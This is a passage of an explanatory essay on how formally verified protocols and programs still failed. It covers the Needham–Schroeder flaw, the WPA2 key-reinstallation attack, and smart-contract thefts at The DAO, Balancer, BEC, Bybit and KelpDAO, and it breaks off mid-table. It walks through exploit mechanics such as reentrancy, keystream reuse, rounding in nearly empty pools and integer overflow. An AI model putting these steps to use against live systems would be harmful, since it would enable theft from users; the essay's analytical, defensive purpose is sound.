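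Needham and Schroeder evidently also expected some members to behave badly. They wrote that a "shoddy" authentication server must not be able to affect communication between clients of other servers, and that outsiders will be careful in dealing with its clients. Another of their protocols lets a third party verify who sent a message, which is most useful when a sender might later deny it. But they never stated that the three-message exchange depends on having no untrustworthy members.

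Once strangers can join the network, the reply helps users little. The specification S is unchanged but E is false, as with the lift whose brakes had worn. People now routinely open secure sessions with strangers, for example when they shop online. The large networks in the paper's title already had many independent authorities registering names, so nobody could have vouched for every member. A contacted I, but the person deceived is B, who may have been careful never to deal with anyone dishonest.

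Even in a closed network of honest people, an attacker can steal a member's key and carry out Lowe's attack under that member's name. Paulson (1998), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, therefore gives the attacker the private keys of an unspecified set of participants, on the principle that the loss of one person's key should not harm communication between others. The 1978 paper excludes this case too, by assuming that every participant computes in a secure environment.

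Needham and Schroeder responded differently when critics raised another missing event. In their protocol for conventional encryption, A sends B a package containing a new session key, and B then checks that the sender knows the key. An attacker who had recorded the package and later learned the old key could resend the package and pass the check. When Denning and Sacco pointed this out, *Authentication Revisited* discussed a solution, although Needham and Schroeder could have answered that their original paper assumed nobody loses a key. Paulson's model includes an event for such accidents, called Oops.

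A more powerful attacker doesn't always make a better model, though. Paulson complains about published "attacks" in which a participant accepts two nonces in a field meant for one, or random junk in place of a timestamp. Real message fields have fixed lengths, so a real program would reject both. One student's attack of this sort even entered a database that researchers use to evaluate verification tools. The missing premise is that nobody can confuse one type of field with another. This is true of the systems in question, so stating it is enough. Lowe's attack, by contrast, required a change to the protocol because the missing premise was false of the networks people went on to build.

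### Two proofs for Wi-Fi and an event in neither

By 2017 nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks relied on a security protocol called WPA2. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. Each side contributes a nonce, and both derive a session key from the two nonces and a secret they already share, which may come from the Wi-Fi password. When the device receives message 3, it installs the key, meaning that it starts using the key for encryption, and message 4 confirms this to the access point.

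To encrypt a packet of data, the device uses the session key and a packet number to generate a string of random-looking bits, the keystream. It combines the keystream with the data by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The packet number starts from zero when the device installs the key, and increases with every packet. It must never repeat under the same key. Suppose two packets, P and Q, get the same keystream K. The attacker sees P ⊕ K and Q ⊕ K, and since

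(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (Q ⊕ K) = P ⊕ Q,

anyone who knows or guesses P can compute Q without the key.

In 2005 He and colleagues proved that WPA2's four-message handshake authenticates the two sides and gives them a secret key. Other proofs covered the encryption, provided that no packet number repeats under the same key. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls that someone at a doctoral defence in July 2016 asked whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, given these proofs and 14 years without an attack.

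Vanhoef later noticed, while reading the code of the operating system OpenBSD, a call to the function that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if the function ran twice. With Frank Piessens, Vanhoef then worked out how an attacker could make this happen:

1. The attacker gets between the device and the access point and passes on messages 1 to 3.
2. The device installs the key, sets the packet number to zero and sends message 4. The attacker blocks message 4.
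3. The device begins to send encrypted data.
4. The access point has received no confirmation, so it sends message 3 again.
5. The device installs the same key again and resets the packet number to zero. Its next packets reuse keystream from step 3.

Radio noise can trigger the same reset with no attacker present, if it destroys message 4. The session key stays secret, so the attack doesn't contradict the 2005 proof. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs*, a blog post on the attack, describes that proof as apparently correct. The encryption proofs relied on a premise about packet numbers that only the handshake could make true. The handshake proof couldn't establish that premise, because its model left out key installation and repeated messages. Apparently nobody had looked closely at how the handshake and the encryption worked together.

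Any cryptographer would know that a packet number must not restart under the same key. It is harder to tell whether a lost confirmation makes it restart, because somebody would have to work that out from the standard. Vanhoef notes that the original text described the handshake in pseudocode and did not define when a device accepts a message. According to Cryptography Engineering, outside researchers also had trouble obtaining the text, which engineers had written in private meetings. Windows and iOS 10 escaped this form of the attack because they departed from the standard and rejected the repeated message 3.

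IEEE, which publishes the standard, added a countermeasure, but it was incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it using sleep mode, a power-saving feature. They focused on the group key, which an access point shares with all its devices for broadcasts. They combined ordinary key messages with sleep-mode messages to make a device reinstall an older group key after it had installed a new one. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and called for a formal model of the standard.

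Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show these attacks. They used Tamarin, an automated prover with a Dolev–Yao attacker, and included several things that the 2005 proof had left out:

- Deriving a key and installing it are separate steps.
- The two sides can send and receive messages repeatedly, so the model has loops where the earlier one ran in a straight line.
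- Messages wait in a queue, and the sender encrypts each one with whatever key is installed when it leaves the queue.
- Devices can go to sleep, and they receive the current group key when they wake.
- An attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number learns the key.

Without the last rule, the other additions would not have exposed the loss of secrecy. Tamarin normally treats encryption as perfect, so a device in the model could have reinstalled its key and reused packet numbers without revealing anything to the attacker. The rule exaggerates the damage, since reusing a packet number doesn't usually reveal the whole key, but a proof that holds against this stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one.

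When Cremers and colleagues left out the countermeasures, the model reproduced the attacks. They then added two rules that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. A device must not reset the packet number of a currently installed key, and it must delete its group key before going to sleep. With these rules, they proved that the session and group keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides, provided the attacker hasn't obtained the shared secrets the keys depend on. The proof consists of about 70 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, and takes Tamarin around two hours. Tamarin spends nearly all of that time on two lemmas stating that neither side reuses a packet number.

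The team also identified three simplifications in the 2005 proof by He and colleagues, each of which would have hidden the original attack by itself. The proof did not model the properties of the encryption layer, and it left out the transitions that reset counters. The only counter it included was the one for the group key, and it stated as an invariant (a condition that must hold in every reachable state) that this counter only goes up. Devices that follow the standard can violate this invariant.

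Cremers and colleagues list six assumptions. One is that a single connection never runs the four-message handshake and a group-key update at the same time, which they believe is what the standard intends. Their model doesn't cover side channels such as timing, or mistakes in particular products. They also leave open whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall a group key, which would let the attacker replay old broadcasts to the device without violating any of the properties they proved.

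### Ideal encryption and exclusive-or

A model can include the right participants and still misdescribe an operation they perform. Paulson gives an example from his own work, a recursive authentication protocol that can authenticate any number of participants to one another and give them session keys in a single run. To avoid American export controls on encryption, the protocol hid the session keys by combining them with a random-looking quantity using exclusive-or. Paulson had no way to reason about exclusive-or and thought this feature "rather silly", so he verified a version with ideal encryption, which he regarded as the real protocol. The version with exclusive-or turned out to let any participant who cheats obtain all the session keys from that run.

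Exclusive-or, like encryption, can hide a key from people who lack the right secret, but knowing one key hidden with exclusive-or can reveal another, which ideal encryption prevents. Suppose a server hides two session keys, K₁ and K₂, by combining each with the same quantity M. Everyone on the network can see K₁ ⊕ M and K₂ ⊕ M, and combining the two gives K₁ ⊕ K₂, just as with the reused keystream in WPA2. A participant who is entitled to K₁ can then work out K₂. If the server has also hidden K₂ and a third key with another shared quantity, the participant can use K₂ to get the third key, and so on.

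Paulson's model does allow for dishonest members, since the attacker can take part in normal runs and the other participants accept it as honest. Paulson deliberately left out the exclusive-or because he judged that it didn't matter. He thinks the incentives in his field encourage such omissions, because people who verify protocols get credit for proofs, while other security researchers get credit for attacks.

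Peter Ryan and Steve Schneider, who knew of the proof, argued that verifying an abstract protocol does not show that an implementation is correct, even when its encryption seems correct by itself. Paulson adds that correctness properties "do not seem to compose" in security. He had also verified an abstract version of TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and he mentions its many broken implementations. The WPA2 repair supports a milder conclusion, because Cremers and colleagues did connect the handshake to the encryption. To do so, they had to state what the encryption needed from the handshake and prove that the handshake supplied it. The corresponding condition for the recursive protocol was that learning one session key should reveal nothing about the others. The exclusive-or in the actual protocol didn't satisfy that condition, although ideal encryption did.

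### Assumptions hidden in protocol standards

Most internet protocols have no formal specification. Their standards consist mainly of prose, with diagrams, pseudocode and often a reference program. The committees that write them deliberately leave some points vague so that manufacturers can make their own choices. In *It Takes a Village*, Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025) observe that people rarely state a protocol's complete requirements or the assumptions about its environment. They also report that writing a formal model commonly exposes hidden assumptions, often before anyone attempts a proof.

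The documents for SIP, which sets up internet phone and video calls, illustrate typical calls with charts in which every message arrives the instant it is sent. In a real network, two messages can cross on the way, so a program may receive one it doesn't expect. A SIP document that took many years to write records seven of these situations. A formal model showed the same seven and 42 more. The charts had supplied a premise about timing, much as Euclid's figures supplied premises about intersections, but the premise about timing was false.

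Another team modelled the protocol by which a phone and its home network agree on a key in 5G. Understanding the standard took several months of expert time, and writing the model was then relatively quick. They found an error that could make the home network confuse two customers and bill one for the other's usage. The standards body corrected it, but a weakness that can reveal a user's identity remained because the design relies on counters in a way that is hard to change.

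Work on QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic, addressed the kind of gap that WPA2 had. The researchers treated every assumption that one side makes about incoming messages as a requirement on what the other side sends. They then generated random messages that the specification allows and sent them to existing programs. If a program can't handle such a message, either the program is faulty or the specification allows too much. They found many errors in the programs this way, and some in the draft standard.

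Formal modelling also finds plain mistakes. Chord is a method for storing and finding data across many computers, and the paper that introduced it claimed "provable correctness". An automated check of a small model showed that the protocol was incorrect under the paper's own assumptions and that none of the seven claimed invariants held. Later work repaired Chord and proved the repaired version correct, using an invariant unlike any of those seven.

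Basin and colleagues recommend partial models and tests based on them, accepting that this gives up certainty about the whole protocol. They also see an opportunity in language models that translate standards into formal notation, but warn that a translator has to cope with gaps and ambiguities in the original and may add errors of its own. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on such translation. Gaps need particular care because if a translator fills one with a plausible guess, the resulting formal model looks complete, and the standard's writers never learn that they left a question open.

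## Smart contracts: true properties that did not protect the money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and update by the same rules. The program can hold money, and it pays out whenever somebody sends it a transaction its code accepts. It takes effect without anyone interpreting it, whereas programmers working from a committee's protocol standard can ask what a vague sentence means.

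If an ordinary contract leads to an absurd payment, a court can ask what the parties meant, and a bank clerk may query the payment before it goes out. Smart contracts usually have neither safeguard. The computers run the code as written, and the payment is normally final within minutes. The code is often public, so anyone can search it for differences between what it does and what its users expect, and the first person to find a requirement gap or a model gap can profit from it.

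### The DAO and the payment that ran code

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors put in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million, according to *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026).

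The attacker used splitDAO, a function that let investors leave the fund with their share. Reduced to its essentials, it worked like this:

1. Look up how much the fund owes the caller.
2. Send the caller that amount.
3. Record that the fund now owes the caller nothing.

The caller can be another smart contract, and on Ethereum a payment to a contract can start that contract's code. When the fund paid the attacker's contract, that contract's code requested another withdrawal before the fund had reached step 3. A reader naturally assumes that step 2 finishes before anything else happens, as when a cashier hands over banknotes.

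Suppose the fund holds 100 ether and owes 10 to the attacker and 90 to everyone else:

| Event | Recorded debt to the attacker | Ether in the fund | Ether the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| The fund pays the first request | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| The fund pays a second request, made during the first | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| The fund pays the tenth request | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| All ten requests reach step 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

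Programmers call this reentrancy. The natural invariant is that the fund holds at least as much ether as it owes. An uninterrupted withdrawal preserves the invariant, because the fund starts out holding 100 and owing 100 and ends up holding 90 and owing 90. But between steps 2 and 3 the fund holds 90 and still records debts of 100, and the attacker's next request starts from that state. A proof that each withdrawal preserves the invariant would have needed the environment assumption that no call begins while another is in progress, which is false on Ethereum.

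Swapping steps 2 and 3 repairs the function, because the debt is then already zero when a second request arrives. Another repair is a lock that rejects new calls until the current one has finished. But on 30 July 2023 attackers drained three pools of the exchange Curve by reentrancy even though the source code had a lock, because some versions of the Vyper compiler gave functions separate locks when they were supposed to share one. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) puts the loss at about $37 million. It also examines the compiled code that the blockchain runs for a later pool, built after the compiler was fixed. It proves that while one of the locked functions that change the pool is running, no locked function of the same pool can start, whatever other code runs in between. The proof has one explicit premise about hashing, that no hash the pool computes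 is zero, the position where the pool stores the lock.

### "Code is law" and the Ethereum fork

Some people replied that nothing had gone wrong at The DAO. They held that "code is law", meaning that the code is the whole agreement and people may do whatever it allows. The DAO's own terms favoured this view, since they gave the code priority over any description of it. In Jackson's vocabulary, this view makes the specification S also the requirement R.

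A serious argument for this view is that people use a blockchain partly because nobody can rewrite the ledger after an outcome they dislike. If a majority can undo one withdrawal, users have to trust its judgement in later disputes too. Intentions are also hard to establish when thousands of strangers share little except the code. But in this case the intention was clear. Investors expected to withdraw their own share, and step 3 would have no purpose if the fund was supposed to pay the same debt ten times.

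In July 2016 Ethereum's developers released software that changed the ledger so that investors could recover their ether. Most users adopted it, and their chain kept the name Ethereum. A minority kept the unaltered ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The majority had in effect decided that the agreement included more than the code. But this remedy, called a hard fork, requires the people who run the network to agree on new software, so few later victims could hope for it.

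### What Certora proved about Balancer

Nobody had formally verified The DAO before the attack. The exchange Balancer, by contrast, had proofs about the type of pool that attackers emptied on 3 November 2025. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported the theft that day and cited the security firm Cyvers's estimate of about $128 million. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, put the total loss for Balancer and the exchanges that had copied its code at more than $120 million.

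A Balancer pool holds two or more kinds of token. Anyone can swap one kind for another at a price that the contract calculates from the pool's balances. People who deposit tokens receive Balancer Pool Tokens (BPT), each representing a share of the pool.

Certora, a company that sells formal verification, worked on these pools from June to September 2022. Its summary, Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022), states that the code is correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written. After the theft, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) described the two main results:

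- **Supply:** the BPT balances of all users together never exceed the total supply of BPT.
- **Minting:** nobody can create new BPT without a corresponding increase in the pool's total assets.

Both properties rule out obvious kinds of theft. Without the minting property, for example, someone could mint shares for nothing and redeem them for other people's deposits. But neither restricts the price at which the pool swaps one token for another, and the attackers took the money through swaps.

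### One unit in a nearly empty pool

In one kind of swap, the user states how much of a token they want and the contract works out the payment. Some tokens are worth slightly more than the asset they represent, so the contract first multiplies the amount by an exchange rate. It calculates in whole numbers of a token's smallest unit and drops any fraction. For ether and many other tokens, that unit is 10⁻¹⁸ of a token.

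Brener and colleagues give a rate from the attack, about 1.058132. For a withdrawal of 17 whole tokens, or 17 × 10¹⁸ units, the product is about 17.988 × 10¹⁸. The contract loses less than one unit, which is an error of less than one part in 10¹⁹. For a withdrawal of 17 units, the product is

17 × 1.058132 ≈ 17.988,

and the contract drops the fraction and counts 17. It has lost less than one unit again, but that is now about 5.5% of the amount, so the user pays too little. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) traces another swap in which 8.918 became 8, an error of about 10%.

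A rounding error of a few units of 10⁻¹⁸ ether is too small to be worth stealing. The attackers made money because Balancer let them run many swaps as one batch and settle their debts at the end. This let them sell BPT they didn't have, take out nearly all the other tokens, and exploit the rounding while the pool was almost empty. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, counted at least 65 small swaps in a single transaction.

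A simplified example, which ignores fees and the effect of large trades on prices, shows how the small error grew. A pool starts with tokens worth 100, and depositors hold 100 BPT. The price of one BPT is the value of the pool divided by the outstanding BPT, which excludes any BPT sold back to the pool.

| Step | Value in the pool | Outstanding BPT | Price of one BPT | Attacker's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
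| Start | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Attacker sells 90 borrowed BPT | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |
| Underpriced swaps take out 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 95 |
| Attacker buys back 90 BPT for 45 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |

The underpriced swaps took only 5, but they halved the price of the 90 BPT that the attacker had to buy back, so the whole attack gained 50. The supply property stayed true throughout because users never held more BPT than existed, and the minting property stayed true because the attacker created no BPT. The depositors still had all their shares at the end, but each share was worth half as much.

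### The properties Certora named afterwards

With hindsight, Certora identified two further properties that would have caught the fault:

- **Round trip:** swapping a token for another and back again never yields more than the original amount.
- **Share value:** no user operation lowers the value of one BPT.

The share-value property fails in the third row of the table, where the price falls from 1.00 to 0.50. Depositors would have agreed to both properties immediately if anyone had asked. Specialists already knew about such properties, since Certora reports that it routinely proves them for other exchanges and for lending contracts. The requirement gap at Balancer arose because the list of properties left out these familiar ones.

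Adding the entries might still not have been enough. To make the proofs manageable, Certora had replaced the pool's arithmetic functions with simpler abstractions, and it now warns that this can hide small rounding errors that accumulate. A round-trip property checked against arithmetic without realistic rounding could have passed, just as a model with perfect encryption would have hidden the Wi-Fi attack. Balancer therefore had a model gap as well as a requirement gap. For the next version, Balancer v3, Certora verified a round-trip rule, but only for a simplified pool, because the full calculation was too complex for its prover. Certora says the rule doesn't exclude every possible attack.

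Writing the right property is also easier after a theft than before. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) describes an attempt to write such properties for past attacks. In 28 cases, the researchers wrote a property that blocks the real attack. Even with hindsight, they failed in 25 others because they lacked time and expertise in the particular contracts.

One of their successes concerns BEC, a token that reportedly lost $900 million in 2018. Its contract let a user send the same amount to several people, and it multiplied the amount by the number of recipients to check that the sender could afford the total. An attacker sent 2²⁵⁵ units to each of two recipients. The total, 2²⁵⁶, is one more than the largest number the contract could store, so the result wrapped round to zero and the check passed. The missing premise was that multiplying two positive whole numbers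 never gives a smaller one, which is true in ordinary arithmetic but not when the machine can only store numbers up to a fixed size.

### A comment that gave the condition

A programmer had documented Balancer's rounding in a comment beside the function. The programmer wrote that rounding ought to go in different directions for different amounts, but that this function always rounded down "as the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". In the version that Certora and BlockSec quote, the programmer added that there is no rounding error unless somebody overrides the function that supplies the scaling factors.

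That condition was true when the programmer wrote it. At the time, the factors only adjusted for decimal places, for instance by multiplying by 10¹², which leaves no fraction to drop when the starting number is whole. From July 2021, Balancer's developers added pools that did override the function, to include exchange rates such as 1.058. Brener and colleagues point out that OpenZeppelin had audited only pools without the override. OpenZeppelin has an interest in saying so, but it gives the dates and versions of the code it reviewed, so others can check.

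Other reviewers had found related rounding problems. In an audit of an older set of Balancer contracts, OpenZeppelin reported that rounding did not always favour the pool. It rated the problem as low severity but noted that exploiting it might be profitable "under extreme conditions". Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says that the company reported a rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, with "undetermined severity". In September 2022, the company reviewed the pools that attackers later emptied, but the library containing the arithmetic was outside the agreed scope.

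Several people had seen the rounding, and one had written down when it would matter. But nobody seems to have stated the assumption behind "minimal", that a pool's balances are always large compared with one unit. This held in normal trading, but the contract did not enforce it, and an attacker could make it false within a single transaction.

After the theft, some people stepped in to enforce what the code was intended to do. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), Sonic Labs, which runs another blockchain, froze the suspected attackers' accounts within two hours. At StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, a seven-party emergency group used its special powers to destroy the tokens in the attacker's wallet and issue replacements to an address controlled by StakeWise's community. Such powers let people intervene when the code permits a theft, but token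 holders must trust those people not to take tokens from the wrong person.

### Bybit: valid signatures without informed consent

Unlike Balancer's arithmetic, which was wrong by its own programmers' standards, the contract used by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit made the checks its programmers intended. Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a multisig wallet, a smart contract that carries out a transaction only if enough of its designated owners have signed it. Attackers stole about $1.5 billion from it on 21 February 2025. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), which analyses an independent archive of such incidents, puts the loss at $1.44 billion and classes the theft as phishing.

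Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025), in *The Bybit Incident*, reconstruct the attack from the blockchain's records:

1. The attackers tampered with the web interface that the owners used to review transactions. It displayed a routine transaction, but the owners' devices signed a different one.
2. The signed transaction told the wallet to run the attackers' code by means of delegatecall, an instruction that lets another contract's code act as if it were the wallet's own.
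3. That code overwrote the address at which the wallet looks up its program.
4. The wallet now ran the attackers' program, which contained functions for emptying it.

The owners also used hardware wallets, small devices that keep the signing key off the computer. These devices did not display the full meaning of what the owners were signing, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* explains.

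Neither company reports whether anyone had formally verified the wallet's code, so the theft can't count as the failure of a particular proof. But the obvious property to prove, that the wallet executes a transaction only when enough owners have signed it, was true during the theft. A valid signature establishes only that somebody used an owner's key on certain data, while Bybit took it to mean that the owner knew what the transaction would do and agreed to it. Similarly, the valve indicator at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, while operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

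It is less clear whether the contract's design was also at fault. Barda and colleagues write that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in a smart contract, but they also call the wallet's reliance on signatures produced outside the blockchain a critical vulnerability. Trail of Bits considers delegatecall a design weakness in this setting and suggests disabling the instruction or making each signature valid only for one specific program. Either change would have stopped the owners from unknowingly replacing the wallet's code, but the same false display could still have led them to approve a large payment to the attackers. Preventing that requires someone to check the transaction on a separate computer, which Trail of Bits also recommends. The company sells the threat modelling that its article promotes, and it acknowledges in a footnote that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside.

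### KelpDAO: one verifier, chosen in a setting

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents deposited ether. Holders can move it between blockchains over a bridge. One blockchain cannot read another, so a bridge needs someone to report what happened on the other chain. KelpDAO's bridge kept rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and released it when an outside verifier signed a message confirming a transfer on the other chain. The company LayerZero supplied the messaging system and ran the verifier.

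On 18 April 2026 the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, for a transfer that had never taken place. This was the largest of the 135 security incidents from the first half of the year in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026). According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malicious software and used the developer's access to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with data about events on other blockchains. They altered two of the servers to send false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools. Then they flooded the outside servers with traffic, which left the verifier dependent on the altered ones.

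The signing keys were safe and the signature was valid. The bridge relied on the verifier to sign only messages about real events. The verifier relied on a set of servers, called the RPC layer, for its information. LayerZero writes that its design "assumed its RPC layer was honest", but the attackers had altered or blocked those servers.

The contract could have required several verifiers to agree, but it was set to require only one. LayerZero reports that KelpDAO had earlier required two. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) says that auditors had examined the underlying contracts repeatedly. Neither source mentions a formal proof. A proof that the contract releases tokens only when every required verifier has signed would have held whether the contract required one verifier or two. The protection it gave would have depended on that number, which an administrator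 could change after the proof.

That number was public on the blockchain before the attack. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have listed the verifier as a component and forced someone to ask what happens if it fails. Runtime Verification sells such models. Its argument is plausible, but the model would only have raised a question that people had already raised. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, maintained that LayerZero had consistently recommended several verifiers and that its protocol had "functioned exactly as intended".

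KelpDAO disputed this account. It replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. KelpDAO also claimed, according to Unchained, that the two companies had reviewed the setup in eight meetings over about two and a half years without a serious warning. About 47% of some 2,665 active applications on LayerZero used a single verifier. In May, LayerZero conceded that it should not have acted as sole verifier for valuable transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). It had not monitored what its verifier was protecting, which created "a risk we simply didn't see", as quoted in The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*. LayerZero's own advice covered the general danger, but apparently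 neither company had acted on it for this bridge.

LayerZero now refuses to be the only verifier for any application, and its verifier must consult several independent sources. This repair depends on a new environment assumption, that the verifiers don't share a weakness. Two verifiers that read the same altered servers would both have signed the false message. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore propose checking whether verifiers share an operator or a data provider, and they warn that separate addresses on the blockchain don't prove independence.

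Wider evidence suggests that KelpDAO is typical of recent bridge thefts. Ahmadvand and colleagues at the Monad Foundation catalogued 72 bridge hacks that took place between June 2021 and July 2026, and checked in each case whether the code did what its programmers had written it to do. Since 2023, 88% of reported losses have come from hacks in which the code did so and the attackers exploited the way people had set up the bridge. A few very large thefts strongly affect that figure, and 43 of the 72 hacks were still due to faults in code.

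They also recommend a safeguard that works even if nobody has identified the missing assumption. A bridge can limit how much money leaves in a given time and have an emergency stop. If V is the value at risk, C₀ the amount that can leave at once, r the rate at which this allowance refills, and Δ the time until someone stops the bridge, then

loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ}.

With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, an attacker can take at most $(1 + 1/24) million ≈ $1.04 million. In the model, KelpDAO would have lost this amount. The bound holds however the attacker got in, but only if someone notices within the hour and the attacker cannot lift the limit. At Bybit, one transaction replaced the wallet's entire program, so it would also have removed any limit written into that program.

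## Verified software: the boundary of the proof

Developers of verified software generally know that a proof covers only part of what runs, and they try to keep the trusted base small. Many publish both code and proofs, so others can look for faults and see whether each one is inside or outside the part the proof covers.

### What the proof takes on trust

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, list their trust assumptions unusually fully. They verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, that are written in the programming language Rust. Two tools extract a model of the Rust code and translate it into Lean. AI agents then write proofs that the model computes what the published standard prescribes and never stops with a run-time error. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step,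 accepts or rejects these proofs, so nobody has to trust the agents. People do have to trust:

- the Lean version of each standard, and the theorems about the functions that other programs call, because these fix what "correct" means;
- the models of special processor instructions, which the team transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals, and of some functions in Rust's standard library;
- the Rust compiler, the two translation tools, and Lean's kernel together with two of its automatic procedures;
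- the surrounding code, which must meet the preconditions of the functions it calls.

A simplified function in the paper shows why the last item matters. It computes a number's remainder after division by 3,329, and its theorem covers only inputs below 6,658. If unverified code passes it 6,658 or more, the theorem doesn't apply. The proofs also don't cover timing leaks, which SymCrypt's developers test for separately.

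This still greatly reduces what people have to read. The formal standards and the trusted instruction models take up 2,827 lines. A reviewer should read those and the main theorems, but can skip about 125,000 lines of proof.

The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime is one of many faults in such tools. *Project Everest* (2025), a retrospective by the team behind the verified cryptographic library HACL\*, reports 26 soundness bugs in the proof language F\*, meaning bugs that let the checker accept a false statement. Most of these arose only in unusual programs. The team also found six bugs in the translation from F\* to C, all through tests that gave wrong results. In one, the source program computed (255 + 1)/2 in 8-bit arithmetic, where 255 + 1 wraps around to 0, so the answer was 0. The C version gave 128 because C widens the numbers before adding them.

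### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers searched the code and documentation for assumptions that might be false. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

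They found 16 faults. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for such faults.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that the consistency guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their model hold. They were right, but their own shim layer didn't provide those properties. Verdi's shim layer erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash at that moment destroyed both.

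One of the eleven faults is harder to classify. A Verdi server crashed while helping a recovering server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory. The proof covered what the function returns, but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer fault because the limit comes from the runtime.

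The worst tool fault was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. It stopped reading after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It then reported every program as verified, even one that asserted something false. This could easily happen in practice because the IronFleet package included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

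The faults were mostly in a few hundred lines of interface code, a tiny part of a trusted base that also includes the operating system and the prover. Fonseca and colleagues focused on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. But IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no shim-layer faults.

### IronFleet and the repeated request

IronFleet's specification fault did not harm the running program. Suppose a client asks a server to add one to a counter, and the reply gets lost. The client can't tell whether the server received the request, so it sends the request again. The server should detect the duplicate and add one only once. IronFleet's server did this by keeping track of the requests it had already handled.

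Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of its example application, a counter, and proved by machine that a single operation could take the counter to any value. The specification was therefore too weak to rule out servers that carry out one request many times.

The developers confirmed the behaviour but didn't agree that it was a bug. They had proved that the server was linearizable, meaning that each operation appears to take effect at one moment between request and reply. As they understood it, linearizability does not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, and an application could filter out repeated requests itself. They said they had known about the omission, and they added a comment to the source code documenting it.

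That division of labour between a library and its applications is reasonable if the people who write the applications know about it. Before the comment, they would have had to work it out from the specification, and Fonseca and colleagues say that it wasn't obvious to them at first. The proof also didn't protect against a later programmer removing the check by mistake. Beyond the IronFleet case, *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), which generates checkable certificates that a specification is weak, cites ten more specification bugs in six verified systems.

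### The thirteen bugs in libcrux and hpke-rs

In 2026 a dispute about the cryptographic library libcrux raised the question of what "verified" covers. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, which Firefox and the messaging app Signal use. A tool called hax translates parts of the library's Rust code into F\* for proof. According to *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), the first in a series of posts by the security company Symbolic Software, libcrux was advertised as offering "the highest level of assurance".

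Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, a paper from the same company, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. The count has changed over time, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives sixteen across six projects. The thirteen in the paper's June revision divide as follows:

| Kind of fault | Number | Example | Reported effect on running code |
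|---|---|---|---|
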